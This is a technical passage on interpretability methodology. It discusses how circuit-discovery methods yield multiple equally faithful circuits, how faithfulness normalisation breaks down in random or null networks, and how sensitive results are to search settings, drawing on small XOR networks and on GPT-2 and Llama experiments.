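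Normalising the score makes the problem worse, because the formula divides by the gap between the full network's score and the empty circuit's, which can be close to zero in a random network. If the circuit scores 0.05, the full network 0.02 and the empty circuit 0.01, the circuit's normalised faithfulness is (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.02 − 0.01), or 4. If the empty circuit's score, which is meaningless here, is 0.03 instead, the result is −2. Rai and colleagues ran into the same problem in a trained network.

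Passing a test based on the task score itself, such as the share of correct names, would show little more than that the trained model can do the task. Even a barely working circuit in the trained model would easily beat the random networks, unless the search had produced circuits in them that could also do the task.

A sensible precaution is to report the scores of the full network and the empty circuit before normalising, and to set a minimum gap between them in advance. If a null network's gap is below the minimum, the appropriate conclusion is that the network has no circuit for the task.

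Conmy and colleagues reasoned similarly that a network without the behaviour should yield no circuit, and they ran circuit searches on "reset networks", whose trained weights they had permuted. Their algorithm can in principle return no circuit, because it removes an edge whenever doing so raises the KL divergence by less than the threshold τ. If a network's output hardly depends on the names in the prompt, almost every removal stays under the threshold, so the algorithm removes almost every edge. By contrast, an algorithm that keeps a fixed number of top-ranked edges always returns a circuit of that size, so the researcher has to judge from the circuit's score whether it is real.

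The objection is weaker for nulls that keep some of the behaviour. A model with one block of layers reinitialised may still be partly able to do the task, and a partly trained checkpoint may already do it, though poorly. The gap between the full network and the empty circuit is then large enough for the scores to be meaningful. But such a network may contain part of the real mechanism, so finding a circuit in it is not necessarily a false positive.

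### Dozens of perfect circuits in a tiny network

A few random networks do have a behaviour by luck. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined some of these in a study of networks small enough that every possible circuit could be tested. Most of its networks learned logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and called it perfect if it made no errors.

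One trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each contained 85 perfect circuits. It has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which connections to keep. If each of the 85 circuits corresponds to one of these combinations, about one combination in 3,000 is perfect. Any of the 85 would therefore beat more than 99.9% of random sets of connections, and the comparison wouldn't help in choosing between them.

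Each perfect circuit also had multiple possible interpretations, meaning ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activity. The researchers found an average of about 536 per circuit. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five.

Further training didn't significantly reduce the number of circuits. Networks that stopped training at a high error had fewer circuits, but the number didn't change significantly as the researchers lowered the final error further. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so they might have fewer alternatives per task than a network that only computes XOR, but they are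 also vastly larger.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each and a single output. These layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their behaviour.

The researchers found some randomly initialised networks that happened to compute a logic gate without any training, and these also had multiple explanations. The circuits in these networks do compute the gate, so they aren't false positives. But the networks were never trained, so a faithful circuit doesn't have to be something the network learned. The researchers picked these networks because they worked, and an ordinary reinitialised network wouldn't have passed that selection.

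### Choosing between equally faithful circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem of parallel circuits to a network with two neurons, A and B. Each copies the input, 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either is 1. Either neuron alone is perfectly faithful under zero ablation. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size and play identical roles.

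Intervening on the neurons distinguishes the three circuits. If the input is 0 and the experimenter forces A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0 because it doesn't include A. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when the experimenter changes B. Only the circuit with both neurons matches the full network's output every time.

In a large model, researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will distinguish the alternative circuits. They can make the comparison stricter by comparing logits instead of final answers or by adding unusual prompts, but several circuits may still score equally well on any finite set of tests.

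Similar ties occur in language models. Méloux and colleagues ran the EAP-IG algorithm on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying how it combined scores across prompts and which replacement signals it used. One choice of settings gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave one with ten. The two circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, but they shared only three edges.

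For IOI in the same model, seven choices of algorithm and settings gave different circuits of three to 12 edges. All of them disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so none describes the model's behaviour well enough to count as a rival explanation.

Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability from non-identifiability. A circuit is unstable if it changes when the researcher uses different prompts, and some of that change may be noise that more data would remove. Non-identifiability means several circuits would be equally good even with unlimited data.

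Edge scores are noisy. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of cutting an edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. For the fast estimates of EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. With these standard deviations, an average over 100 independent prompts is uncertain by about 5% for the exact effect and at least 10% for the EAP estimate. This is enough to move edges near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

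The average overlap between circuits rose from 56% to 79% when the researchers drew new datasets instead of resampling the original prompts. One could tell noise from non-identifiability by repeating the search with more and more prompts. If the overlap approached 100%, the earlier differences were noise. If the search kept switching between a few equally faithful circuits, more data would probably not help.

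Every setting that a researcher can change widens the search further. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried thousands of combinations of settings for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, all taken from published code. The combinations varied the algorithm, type of ablation, score and size threshold. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, for a total of 3,218 distinct circuits. The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%.

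Much of this is due to size. About a third of the combinations gave circuits with ten edges, while others gave 5,000 or 10,000, and a ten-edge circuit can't overlap by more than 0.2% with one of 5,000. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size. He summarised each circuit by its size and which layers dominate, then counted how often two summaries differed. They differed in 27% of equal-size pairs, compared with 42% for random edge sets. So the searches found something that random sets lack, though the settings still considerably affected what they found.

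Pooling all the sizes reversed the comparison, with 73% of pairs differing for the discovered circuits and 68% for the random sets. Random sets of 1,000 edges or more touch every component in the model, so they all get the same description and look consistent only because of their size.

The discovered circuits also behaved differently from each other, agreeing little more than expected by chance. The Pythia copying circuits, by contrast, had different edges from run to run but worked about equally well. Ranking each of the 3,218 circuits against random circuits of the same size, on prompts that no search had used, would show how many are serious candidates.
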